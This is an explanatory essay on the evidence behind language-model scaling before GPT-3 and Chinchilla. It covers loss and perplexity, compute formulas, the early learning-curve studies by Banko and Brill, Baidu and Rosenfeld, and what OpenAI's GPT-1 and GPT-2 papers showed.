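# What was known when language-model scaling was bet on: the evidence before GPT-3 and Chinchilla

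## The scaling bet and the claims it depended on

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. In 2019 and 2020 the AI company OpenAI bet fast-growing sums on the idea that such models would keep improving, and would become useful, if developers made them larger and trained them on more text. This scaling bet led to GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft backed the same idea in part. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed with a model named Chinchilla that developers had been dividing their budgets badly between model size and the amount of text. How reasonable the bet was depends on what people had measured when they made it.

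### Loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word. In the procedure described in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at each position in a very large body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. Because the text already contains that word, developers can use material from the web without paying anyone to label it.

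Predicting the next word can involve other tasks. A model that gives high probability to the right ending of "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic, and if a question is followed by "A:", predicting the next words means answering it. To generate text, a program picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word.

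Researchers measure success by the loss, in full the cross-entropy loss. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the text goes on with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. The average over a text of T tokens is

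$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

in nats per token, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Lower is better. The loss that matters is the one on text held back from training, since a model could do well on its own training text by memorising it. Even a perfect model would not reach zero, because nobody's next word is fully predictable.

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although all three words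 remain possible at every step.

A loss of 3.00 nats is a perplexity of $e^{3.00}$ = 20.1, and a loss of 2.90 nats is a perplexity of 18.2. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats cuts perplexity by a little under 10%, whatever the starting loss. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, lists a perplexity of 35.8 on Penn Treebank, a standard test text, against a previous record of 46.5. That is a drop in loss from 3.84 to 3.58 nats. Such comparisons are valid only between models with the same vocabulary, because a model that splits text into smaller pieces can predict each piece more easily.

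### Parameters, tokens and compute

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its parameters, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C, the training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tie the three together for the transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-2 and its successors. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so four more. Hence

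$$C \approx 6ND.$$

(Their N leaves out the parameters that only encode the vocabulary and the position of words, a bookkeeping choice that gave them cleaner curves.)

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) calculate GPT-3's training compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, C is 6 × 1.746×10¹¹ × 3×10¹¹, or 3.14×10²³ operations. Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, or PF-days. One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64×10¹⁹ operations, so GPT-3 took 3,640 PF-days. A cluster that sustained 100 petaflop/s would have needed a little over five weeks. The formula ignores attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, but Brown and colleagues estimate that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total for the models in their comparison.

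A compute budget fixes the product of N and D but not their ratio. GPT-3's compute could also have trained a model half the size on 600 billion tokens, or one a tenth of the size on 3 trillion. The simplest way to describe the split is the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, which was 1.7 for GPT-3. The compute-optimal allocation is the split that gives the lowest loss for a given C.

### What a power law implies

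A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives the loss as a function of N, D or C. Most of the ones that matter here are power laws, for example

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Under such a law, multiplying N by some factor always multiplies L by the same amount, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, as long as the model has enough data and enough training. Ten times the parameters is 3.32 doublings, and 0.95 to the power 3.32 is 0.84. A hundred times is twice as many doublings, which gives 0.71. For a model that starts at 3.00 nats:

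| Parameters | Loss multiplied by | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 2× | 0.95 | 2.85 | 17.3 |
| 10× | 0.84 | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 100× | 0.71 | 2.13 | 8.4 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by 0.47 nats. The second adds ten times as many parameters as the first and reduces it by 0.40. The loss falls steadily, but halving it would take a model on the order of ten thousand times larger. The formula does not determine whether a reduction of 0.4 nats justifies the larger model.

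A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend, but extending it does not show where the line will bend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data, but said the line must eventually bend because language is never wholly predictable.

### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of web text, each more than ten times what its predecessor GPT had.
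- 22 July 2019: Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in a partnership with OpenAI, to build a platform for new AI technologies on Azure, its cloud-computing service.
- 23 January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.
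- March 2022: Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, presented Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same compute.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling laws were public. OpenAI may already have had the results by then, because laboratories know their findings before they publish them, and Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the GPT-2 announcement and the scaling-law paper. But an outsider judging the investment at the time had less evidence than an outsider judging GPT-3.

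### Five claims and how to check them

"Scaling works" sounds like one proposition. For the bet to pay off in full, though, five separate things had to be true:

1. Loss would keep falling as models, data and compute grew.
2. Lower loss would bring useful abilities.
3. Someone could pay for the compute.
4. Engineers could train models of that size on real machines.
5. Developers were dividing the budget well between model size and data.

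A person could accept some of these claims and doubt others, and the evidence for them varied widely in quality. Some of it was interpolation, which means estimating a value inside the range already measured. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a forecast for a model with 500 million is an interpolation. A forecast for 175 billion is an extrapolation, because it extends the fitted curve to more than a hundred times the size of the largest model they trained. Nobody can build anything at a new scale without extrapolating, but the strength of an extrapolation depends on how far it reaches, how earlier ones turned out, and whether there is a reason for the curve's shape. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. A claim with no curve to extend rests on conviction,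 which may be well informed and turn out right but cannot be tested in advance.

Advance checks were practical because small training runs use much less compute than large ones. By C = 6ND, a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs 1% of the compute. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. By their figures, together these took about 516 PF-days, a seventh of what the full model took.

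The claim that loss keeps falling with scale has the cleanest test. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to all but the largest, predicts the loss of the largest and then measures it. If the prediction holds, the developer scales up tenfold and repeats the process. This replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones, although the final step always goes beyond the data. If the curve bends, the developer can stop with most of the money unspent.

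Usefulness is much harder to establish, since customers don't pay for lower loss itself. *N-gram Language Models* gives the textbook caution that lower perplexity usually goes along with better performance on real tasks but does not guarantee it, so researchers should confirm the gain by testing on the task itself. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it hypothesized that performance on language tasks would improve with more compute and data. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues still listed the link between loss and performance on language tasks as something to investigate.

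Researchers could test this claim by giving models of several sizes the same tasks and seeing whether scores rose as loss fell. At the time, most developers prepared a model for a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. The scaling bet came to rely on two settings that leave the parameters unchanged. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction. In the few-shot setting, the prompt also contains a few worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the tests of GPT-3. If scores in these settings climb steadily with size, researchers can extend the trend to larger models. Even so, this claim left more room for conviction than the other four. An ability that every small model lacks leaves no trend to extend, and Kaplan and colleagues thought that smooth improvements in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. Benchmarks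 also don't measure whether people will pay for the result.

The price of a single run, by contrast, can mostly be calculated by dividing C by the speed the machines sustain and multiplying by the price of machine time. A lab can then compare the result with the money it has. OpenAI (2019), announcing Microsoft's investment, wrote that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" and that it meant to cover the costs by licensing technology instead of building a product. Even a correct calculation for one model doesn't settle who will pay for the next, at ten times the price. That depended on investors' patience or on revenue, and revenue depended on the models being useful, so any doubt about their usefulness was also a doubt about financing.

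Engineers could largely find out from trial runs whether they could train such a model. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and training needs working memory on top of that. Brown and colleagues had to spread the model over many GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, by splitting both individual layers and the stack of layers. A trial of a few hundred steps at full size shows whether the model fits and how fast it runs, but not whether training will stay stable for weeks. Errors at this scale are also expensive to undo. A bug in the software meant to keep benchmark questions out of GPT-3's training text let some through, and Brown and colleagues found it too costly to retrain the model.

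To find the best way to divide a compute budget C between model size and training tokens, a developer can hold C fixed, train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows, and see which ends with the lowest loss. Repeating this at a few small budgets shows how the best size grows with compute, and the developer extends that trend to the large run. Training follows a learning-rate schedule, which increases the size of the updates at the start (the warmup) and shrinks it later (the decay). For a fair comparison, each model's schedule should end when its training does. A poor split would not have made the scaling bet fail. Loss would still have fallen, but by less than the same compute could have achieved, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that this had happened. They also point out that it is usually feasible to train a model of this size only once, so a developer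 has to choose the split beforehand, based on the small runs.

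## Learning curves measured before 2020

The scaling bet rested on five claims, and the one with the longest record of measurement was that loss would keep falling. A learning curve shows how a model's error on unseen data falls as its training set grows. Researchers had published such curves for language tasks by 2001. By September 2019, four months before OpenAI published its scaling laws, two groups had published formulas for predicting the error of large training runs from small ones.

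### A billion words in 2001

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) came out of an effort at Microsoft to build a better grammar checker. Before trying to invent better algorithms, the two researchers tested how existing ones would perform with far more training text. The task was to pick the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand, as in next-word prediction. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained four simple learning algorithms on increasingly large portions of them.

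The accuracy of Banko and Brill's classifiers rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training data, and it was still rising at a billion words, where their data ended. The classifiers chose wrongly between "then" and "than" 3.8% of the time after a million words and 1.2% after a billion. For "among" and "between", the error fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. Banko and Brill suggested that the field might do better to spend its money on text than on algorithms. The gains depended on correct labels, though. When they trained the classifiers on new text that the classifiers had labeled, accuracy improved a little and then declined. For most language tasks in 2001, people had to write the labels by hand, which limited how far anyone could follow Banko and Brill's suggestion.

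Accuracy can't keep rising at a steady rate forever, because it can't exceed 100%. An error rate that follows a power law can keep falling without reaching zero. The two trends can look much the same within the range of one experiment, but extrapolating them gives different predictions, so it mattered which was right.

### How Baidu measured its curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves at the Chinese internet company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They started from published models that had recently held records on large datasets. For each model, they shuffled the dataset and took a series of portions, each about twice the size of the last: 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. They scored every model on one validation set held back from training.

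For the smallest shard they trained many versions of the model, with different numbers of layers and different widths, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Its size gave them a starting guess for the next shard. There they tried a range of mostly larger models, usually with several learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples a model processes between updates), and again kept the best. By the largest shard they had a list of data sizes D, each with the lowest error ε they could reach, and to this list they fitted a power law:

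$$\varepsilon(D) = kD^{g}$$

Here k is a constant and g is the exponent, which is negative because error falls as data grows.

The search over model sizes was essential because a model of fixed size stops improving once it has more data than it can absorb. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. By picking the best size for each shard, the team measured the effect of more data without model size limiting the results.

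They did this for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. The longest runs took six weeks. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents.

| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Data needed to cut the error by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Loss | −0.066 | 4.9× |
| Language modelling, characters | Loss | −0.094 | 3.1× |
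| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 2.3× |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 1.4× |
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 1.4× |

The rows use different measures of error, so they are only loosely comparable. But every task had a range of dataset sizes over which the power law fitted well. With very little data, image classifiers did no better than guessing, and the curve was flat. With enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten again at a level of error that more data could not reduce, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

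Most earlier theoretical work predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data halves the error. The measured slopes were all shallower, and those for language were the shallowest. Nobody could explain these slopes, so researchers had to measure the exponent for each new problem.

### Word prediction

For the word-level language models, the team mainly used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks that process text one word at a time and keep a running memory of the earlier words. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most common words in a standard corpus of about a billion words. The shards ran from 0.1% to 40% of that corpus, and over this 400-fold range the loss followed a power law with an exponent of −0.066.

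The best model size also followed a power law. It grew as the amount of data to the power of about 0.7, so with ten times the data, the best model had about five times the parameters. Data therefore grew faster than parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues later recommended very large models and relatively modest amounts of data.

Most surprisingly, Hestness and colleagues found almost the same slope for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones at every data size. In the character-level models, a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) lowered the whole curve by about 5% and hardly changed its steepness. Better designs shifted the curve down, but nothing the team tried made it steeper. If that held generally, a clever design would bring a one-off gain, while more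 data would go on bringing gains. Developers could also compare designs on small datasets, which takes little compute, and scale up only the best one.

When the shards reached about 10% of the corpus, the word models began to do worse than the power law predicted. The team attributed this to bad settings, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap, so the tuned models fell on the predicted line or just above it. That diagnosis was probably right, since larger models are harder to train. But if researchers tune more whenever a result misses the line, and stop once it comes close, the results will tend to look closer to a straight line than if they had tuned every model equally.

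The other reason is that a 400-fold range is too narrow to distinguish similar slopes. The fitted exponents were −0.066 for the LSTMs and −0.070 for the highway networks, a difference that changes the loss by only about 2.4% over that range. The experiment could rule out large differences between these designs but not small ones, and it did not include a transformer.

### The price of a 10% improvement

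In a follow-up paper, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, give the full formula for word models. The loss in nats per word is 13.0 × D^−0.066, with D in words. For 768 million words that comes to 3.37 nats, which was the best result at the time. To cut the loss by 10%, the data has to grow by a factor r such that

$$r^{-0.066} = 0.9, \qquad r = 0.9^{-1/0.066} \approx 4.9.$$

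Reducing the loss from 3.37 to 3.03 nats, or the perplexity from 29 to 21, takes about 3.8 billion words. The best model size grows by a factor of 4.9^0.69, or about 3.0. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, it grows about 15-fold.

That much text was available. The 768 million words took up 3.9 gigabytes, so the 40 gigabytes behind GPT-2 would hold nearly 8 billion words at the same rate. But each further 10% reduction in loss multiplies the data needed by 4.9 again. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000 times the data, which is about 28 trillion words. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes no lower limit on loss, and any real limit would increase the data needed for later reductions.

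Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos made the same kind of calculation for a target loss of 2.48 nats per word, close to published estimates of the lowest loss possible on English. They estimated that reaching it would require 100 times the data, or 77 billion words, and 23 times the parameters, or 23.8 billion. One pass through the data would take about 84 years on a single accelerator chip of the time. Using 2,048 chips and an output layer that needed less computation reduced their estimate to about a week. The target for character models would require 146 billion parameters, and they expected models to reach hundreds of billions.

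That was in September 2019, eight months before GPT-3. The paper warned hardware designers that language modeling would need significant innovation beyond existing ways of spreading training over many chips, and it did not call for anyone to build such a model.

### One formula for data and model size

The Baidu method had a practical weakness for anyone planning a large run. It required a search for the best model at every data size, including the largest, where searching costs the most. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, did away with the search. They fixed the design and all the training settings, made models larger or smaller by a simple rule (mostly by changing their width), and trained on a grid of model sizes and data sizes. The error over the whole grid came close to

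$$\text{error} = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c,$$

where n is the amount of data (D elsewhere) and m is the number of parameters (N).

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to a limited model, and c is the floor. Adding data to a small model shrinks only the first term, so the error levels off at b m^−β + c. Baidu's small speech recognisers had levelled off in this way. Similarly, the error of a large model with too little data levels off at a n^−α + c. Once the constants are known, a developer can work out how large a model is worth training on a given amount of text. The published version applies a further function to the sum to cover the smallest models, which do little better than guessing.

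Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three small language datasets. They used LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters for Penn Treebank, which has 0.9 million words of news for training, and WikiText-2, which has 2 million words from Wikipedia. For WikiText-103, which has 100 million words, they used Transformer-XL, a variant of the transformer, with up to 41 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary.

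They then tested how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it only to models with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the data, and predicting the error of the larger runs. The predictions were off by 0.5% on average on WikiText-103 and by 4.5% on ImageNet, the largest image dataset they used. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations, 1.7% and 4.7%, better indicate how far a single prediction might miss. At a loss of 3.5 nats, 1.7% is about 0.06 nats. Predictions were poor when the small runs had barely improved on guessing, since those runs contain almost no information about the slope.

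This was good evidence that loss could be forecast over one order of magnitude in model size, but weaker evidence about where improvement would end. For Penn Treebank, the fitted constants imply that loss would not fall below about 3.8 nats, however large the model and the dataset. GPT-2, trained on far more text from the web, had already reached 3.58 nats on the same test text seven months earlier. The constant c described the limit for one family of models trained on one small collection of news, not for every model of English.

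### What the curves left open

GPT-3 has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest language model in the grid of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and about 900 times as many as Baidu's largest speech model. Each shard was a random sample of a single dataset, so the curves measured the effect of adding more of the same text. GPT-2 was trained on a large and varied collection of web pages, and nobody had shown that the exponents would carry over to such data.

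Most of the language models were recurrent, while OpenAI was betting on transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later showed that this difference in architecture changes the slope of the learning curve. The study trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and plotted loss against compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Changes to the transformer since 2017 made almost no difference to its slope. These models were also small, and the slopes were measured against compute, whereas Baidu's were measured against data. Still, the rule that design only shifts the curve seems to have held for the designs Baidu compared but not for the transformer, the design that mattered most to the bet. Transformers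 gained more from scale than the LSTM curves suggested, which favoured the bet, but nobody could have known this from those curves in 2019.

Neither group plotted loss against compute, which is what a developer pays for. The Baidu team chose the amount of data and then looked for the best model. They did not ask whether a larger model that stopped training early would have done better with the same compute. *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, a short paper by three of the team, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, contains a hint that it might have. It reports that larger models needed fewer training steps to get close to their lowest loss.

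Rosenfeld and colleagues came closer, because a compute rule follows from their formula. If compute is proportional to parameters (m) times data (n), reaching a given error with the least compute requires m to grow as n to the power α/β. They published this result but did not test it. Their fitted exponents give a power of 1.3 for WikiText-103, 2.4 for Penn Treebank and 4.6 for WikiText-2. In all three cases parameters would grow faster than data, but the powers varied so much that the rule was useless for sizing a real model.

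For language models, both groups measured only the loss and did not check whether a model with a lower loss could answer a question or summarise a page. The translation and speech results did show error falling on practical tasks, but those systems had trained on labelled examples of the same tasks.

### Who noticed

The Baidu paper found readers outside its own field. The Morning Paper's *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a post on a blog that summarised computer-science research, called it "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies. The post advised searching for a good model on small data and then scaling it up, and using the power law to estimate the return on collecting more data. It at first promised an exponential path of improvement, which the author corrected after a reader objected that a power law is not exponential. The medical-AI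 company Aidoc drew lessons for running projects in *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*. Both pieces treated the result as help with planning and budgets, and neither forecast that much larger language models would acquire general abilities.

Some of the people who later made the bet had seen such curves firsthand. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's scaling-law paper, was the first author of a 2016 paper on Baidu's speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. Hestness and colleagues cite that paper as an earlier example of error following a power law, falling as the training data grew.

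Rosenfeld and colleagues identified the Baidu study as the earlier work closest to their own, and their paper was later published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the doctoral thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) wrote that OpenAI had later presented "very similar results" for language models, at a much larger scale.

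## What GPT-1 and GPT-2 showed OpenAI

While Baidu's researchers were fitting curves to loss, OpenAI was training a few language models and testing them on tasks other than predicting text. Three papers, all with Alec Radford as first author, describe what OpenAI had found by February 2019. They contain far fewer measurements than the Baidu study, but they give evidence on whether a language model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at other tasks, which the Baidu study did not examine.

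### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month on four GPUs. Without changing the model, they then fitted a simple classifier to its internal state to test whether that state distinguished favourable from unfavourable opinions. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models.

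Almost all of this ability came from one of the model's 4,096 internal units. On a different set of film reviews, that unit's value alone was enough to classify 92.3% correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9%. Nobody had given the LSTM any sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues thought it might have learned to track sentiment because doing so helps predict the rest of a review.

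The method also ran into what the researchers called a "capacity ceiling". On Yelp reviews of businesses, giving the classifier ten thousand times as many labelled examples improved its accuracy by little more than 1%, and it ended slightly behind an older method that counted short phrases. Part of the problem was that the model had been trained only on product reviews. The paper's suggestions for future work included a larger model and more varied text.

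### GPT-1

OpenAI's next model, in June 2018, was a 12-layer transformer trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for each of 12 benchmarks and beat the previous best result on nine. On one of the nine, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending to a short story, the best accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. The average score dropped by 14.8 points when they skipped the training on books and trained the same network only on the labelled examples, and by 5.6 points when they replaced the transformer with an LSTM.

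A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for the scaling bet. The team looked for ways to get the model to do tasks without fine-tuning. For a multiple-choice question, they picked the answer the model gave the highest average probability per token. For a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was more likely to come next. They repeated these tests during training on the books, and the scores rose steadily.

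The scores were still low. In its post about the model, OpenAI reported about 80% on the film reviews, level with classic methods, but a simple word-matching program did better on question answering. Even so, OpenAI described gains in language modelling as "well correlated" with gains on tasks. It saw plenty of room to scale up, since training had used a single machine with eight GPUs, about 5 gigabytes of text and 0.96 PF-days of compute.

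The rising scores all came from one model at successive stages of training. A network starts with random parameters and can do nothing, so some improvement was to be expected. The experiment showed that learning to predict text teaches a model something about other tasks, but it could not show whether a larger model would learn more.

### WebText and four sizes

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested that directly in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They reasoned that ordinary text is full of demonstrations of tasks. For example, a news story that quotes a French sentence and then gives the English demonstrates translation, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so makes the text easier to predict.

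This required varied text. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was large enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible. The team instead collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had received at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. The resulting collection, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents from 45 million links and totaled 40 gigabytes. The team removed Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them.

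OpenAI trained four transformers on WebText. The smallest was equivalent to GPT-1, and the name GPT-2 at first meant only the largest. The GPT-2 paper gives their sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million. GPT-2 was a modest investment. Brown and colleagues later put its training compute at tens of petaflop/s-days, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the run cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

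### Loss across the four models

The team first tested language modelling itself, on standard collections of text. All the tests were zero-shot, whereas the record-holding models had usually trained on text from the same collection. To compare models with different vocabularies fairly, the team computed the probability of the whole test text and divided by its length in words or characters. The table gives perplexity for the first three tests and accuracy for the last two. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the final word of a passage, which people can do only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. In the Children's Book Test, it must choose which of ten words is missing from a sentence.

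| Parameters | WikiText-103 | Penn Treebank | One Billion Word | LAMBADA | Children's Book Test (common nouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 37.5 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 26.4 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 22.1 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1,542 million | 17.5 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Previous record | 18.3 | 46.5 | 21.8 | 59.2% | 85.7% |

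GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets, but size was not the only reason. Even the smallest model beat the old records on the Children's Book Test and on WikiText-2, where its perplexity was 29.4 against 39.1. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 offer very little training text, so training on WebText gave GPT-2 an enormous advantage. On the much larger WikiText-103, only the largest model beat the record, and the margin was narrow. Removing odd formatting from the test texts had improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, more than that margin. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the largest of the datasets, GPT-2's perplexity was nearly twice the record. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the benchmark's shuffled sentences, which leave a model no wider context.

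Memorisation could also have produced such results if WebText contained the test material, so the team looked for eight-token sequences that appeared in both. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in the test sets also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the test sets' own training sets. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

All four models still underfit WebText, meaning that they had not learned all they could from it. GPT-2 did about as well on held-out pages as on its training pages, whereas a model that had begun to memorise would have done better on the training pages. Performance on both sets of pages improved with model size, and held-out perplexity was still improving when training stopped. These results were an argument for building a larger model, but equally for training the same model for longer, and the experiment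 could not show which would be the better use of compute.

Radford and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to their results, but their numbers allow a rough forecast of the largest model's loss from those of the smaller ones. The forecast in the table below uses a simple power law in the number of parameters, fitted to the first three models. Losses are in nats per word.

| Test text | Predicted loss of GPT-2 | Measured loss |
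|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 2.90 | 2.86 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| Penn Treebank | 3.51 | 3.58 |
| One Billion Word | 3.62 | 3.74 |

The predictions miss by 1.4% to 3.3%, a sizable error given that GPT-2 has only twice the parameters of the next model down and the fitted curves predict a fall of only about 5% per doubling. On One Billion Word, the loss fell only about a third as much as predicted. Three of the four results were worse than predicted, but four models are too few to tell whether the curve was starting to flatten, the largest model needed longer training, or these test texts just differ from WebText in ways that add noise. The team also tuned each model's learning rate by hand, and it did not report how long each one trained, so nobody could plot loss against compute.

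Loss fell with each increase in size across GPT-2's four models, which spanned a 13-fold range, and showed no sign of leveling off. The GPT-2 paper compares its results with those of Hestness and colleagues and suggests that similar trends continue past a billion parameters, though it calls its own evidence much noisier. Within a year, Kaplan and colleagues had measured trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

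### Tasks nobody had trained it for

Reading comprehension was GPT-2's best result outside language modelling. The CoQA dataset pairs a passage with a conversation about it. The team gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and the characters "A:", and took what it generated next as the answer. It scored 55 on F1, which measures how well an answer's words match a reference answer, up to 100. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on the dataset's more than 127,000 questions and answers. People score 89, though, and the best fine-tuned system came close to that. GPT-2 also took shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

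To get summaries from GPT-2, the team added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand that often introduces a summary, to the end of news articles. They scored the output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, barely above the 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and well below the 31.6 for the article's first three sentences. The output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. Without "TL;DR:", the score fell to 15.0, so GPT-2 had learned what the cue means.

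Translation was similar. After a few example pairs, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation, when going from English to French. This was slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system that had learned without translated pairs scored 33.5. It was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the team had removed pages in other languages from its training data. They found only 10 megabytes of French left, about 500 times less than researchers normally used to train systems without translated pairs. "I still think the fact it can do it at all is crazy," Dario Amodei told Vincent (2019) in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*.

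GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine, while systems that could look up documents answered 30% to 50%. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than a program that gives one stock answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", and is right 1.0% of the time. GPT-2 tended to be more accurate when it was more confident, and it correctly answered 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

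GPT-2 also set a record of 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. That was seven points above the previous record, or about 19 more correct answers on a test of only 273 questions.

### How far the task scores could be extended

Radford and colleagues plotted performance on reading, translation, summarisation and factual questions against model size, and described the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. They also found that models beat trivial baselines on translation and question answering only once they were large enough, so small models' results on those tasks were of little use for extrapolation.

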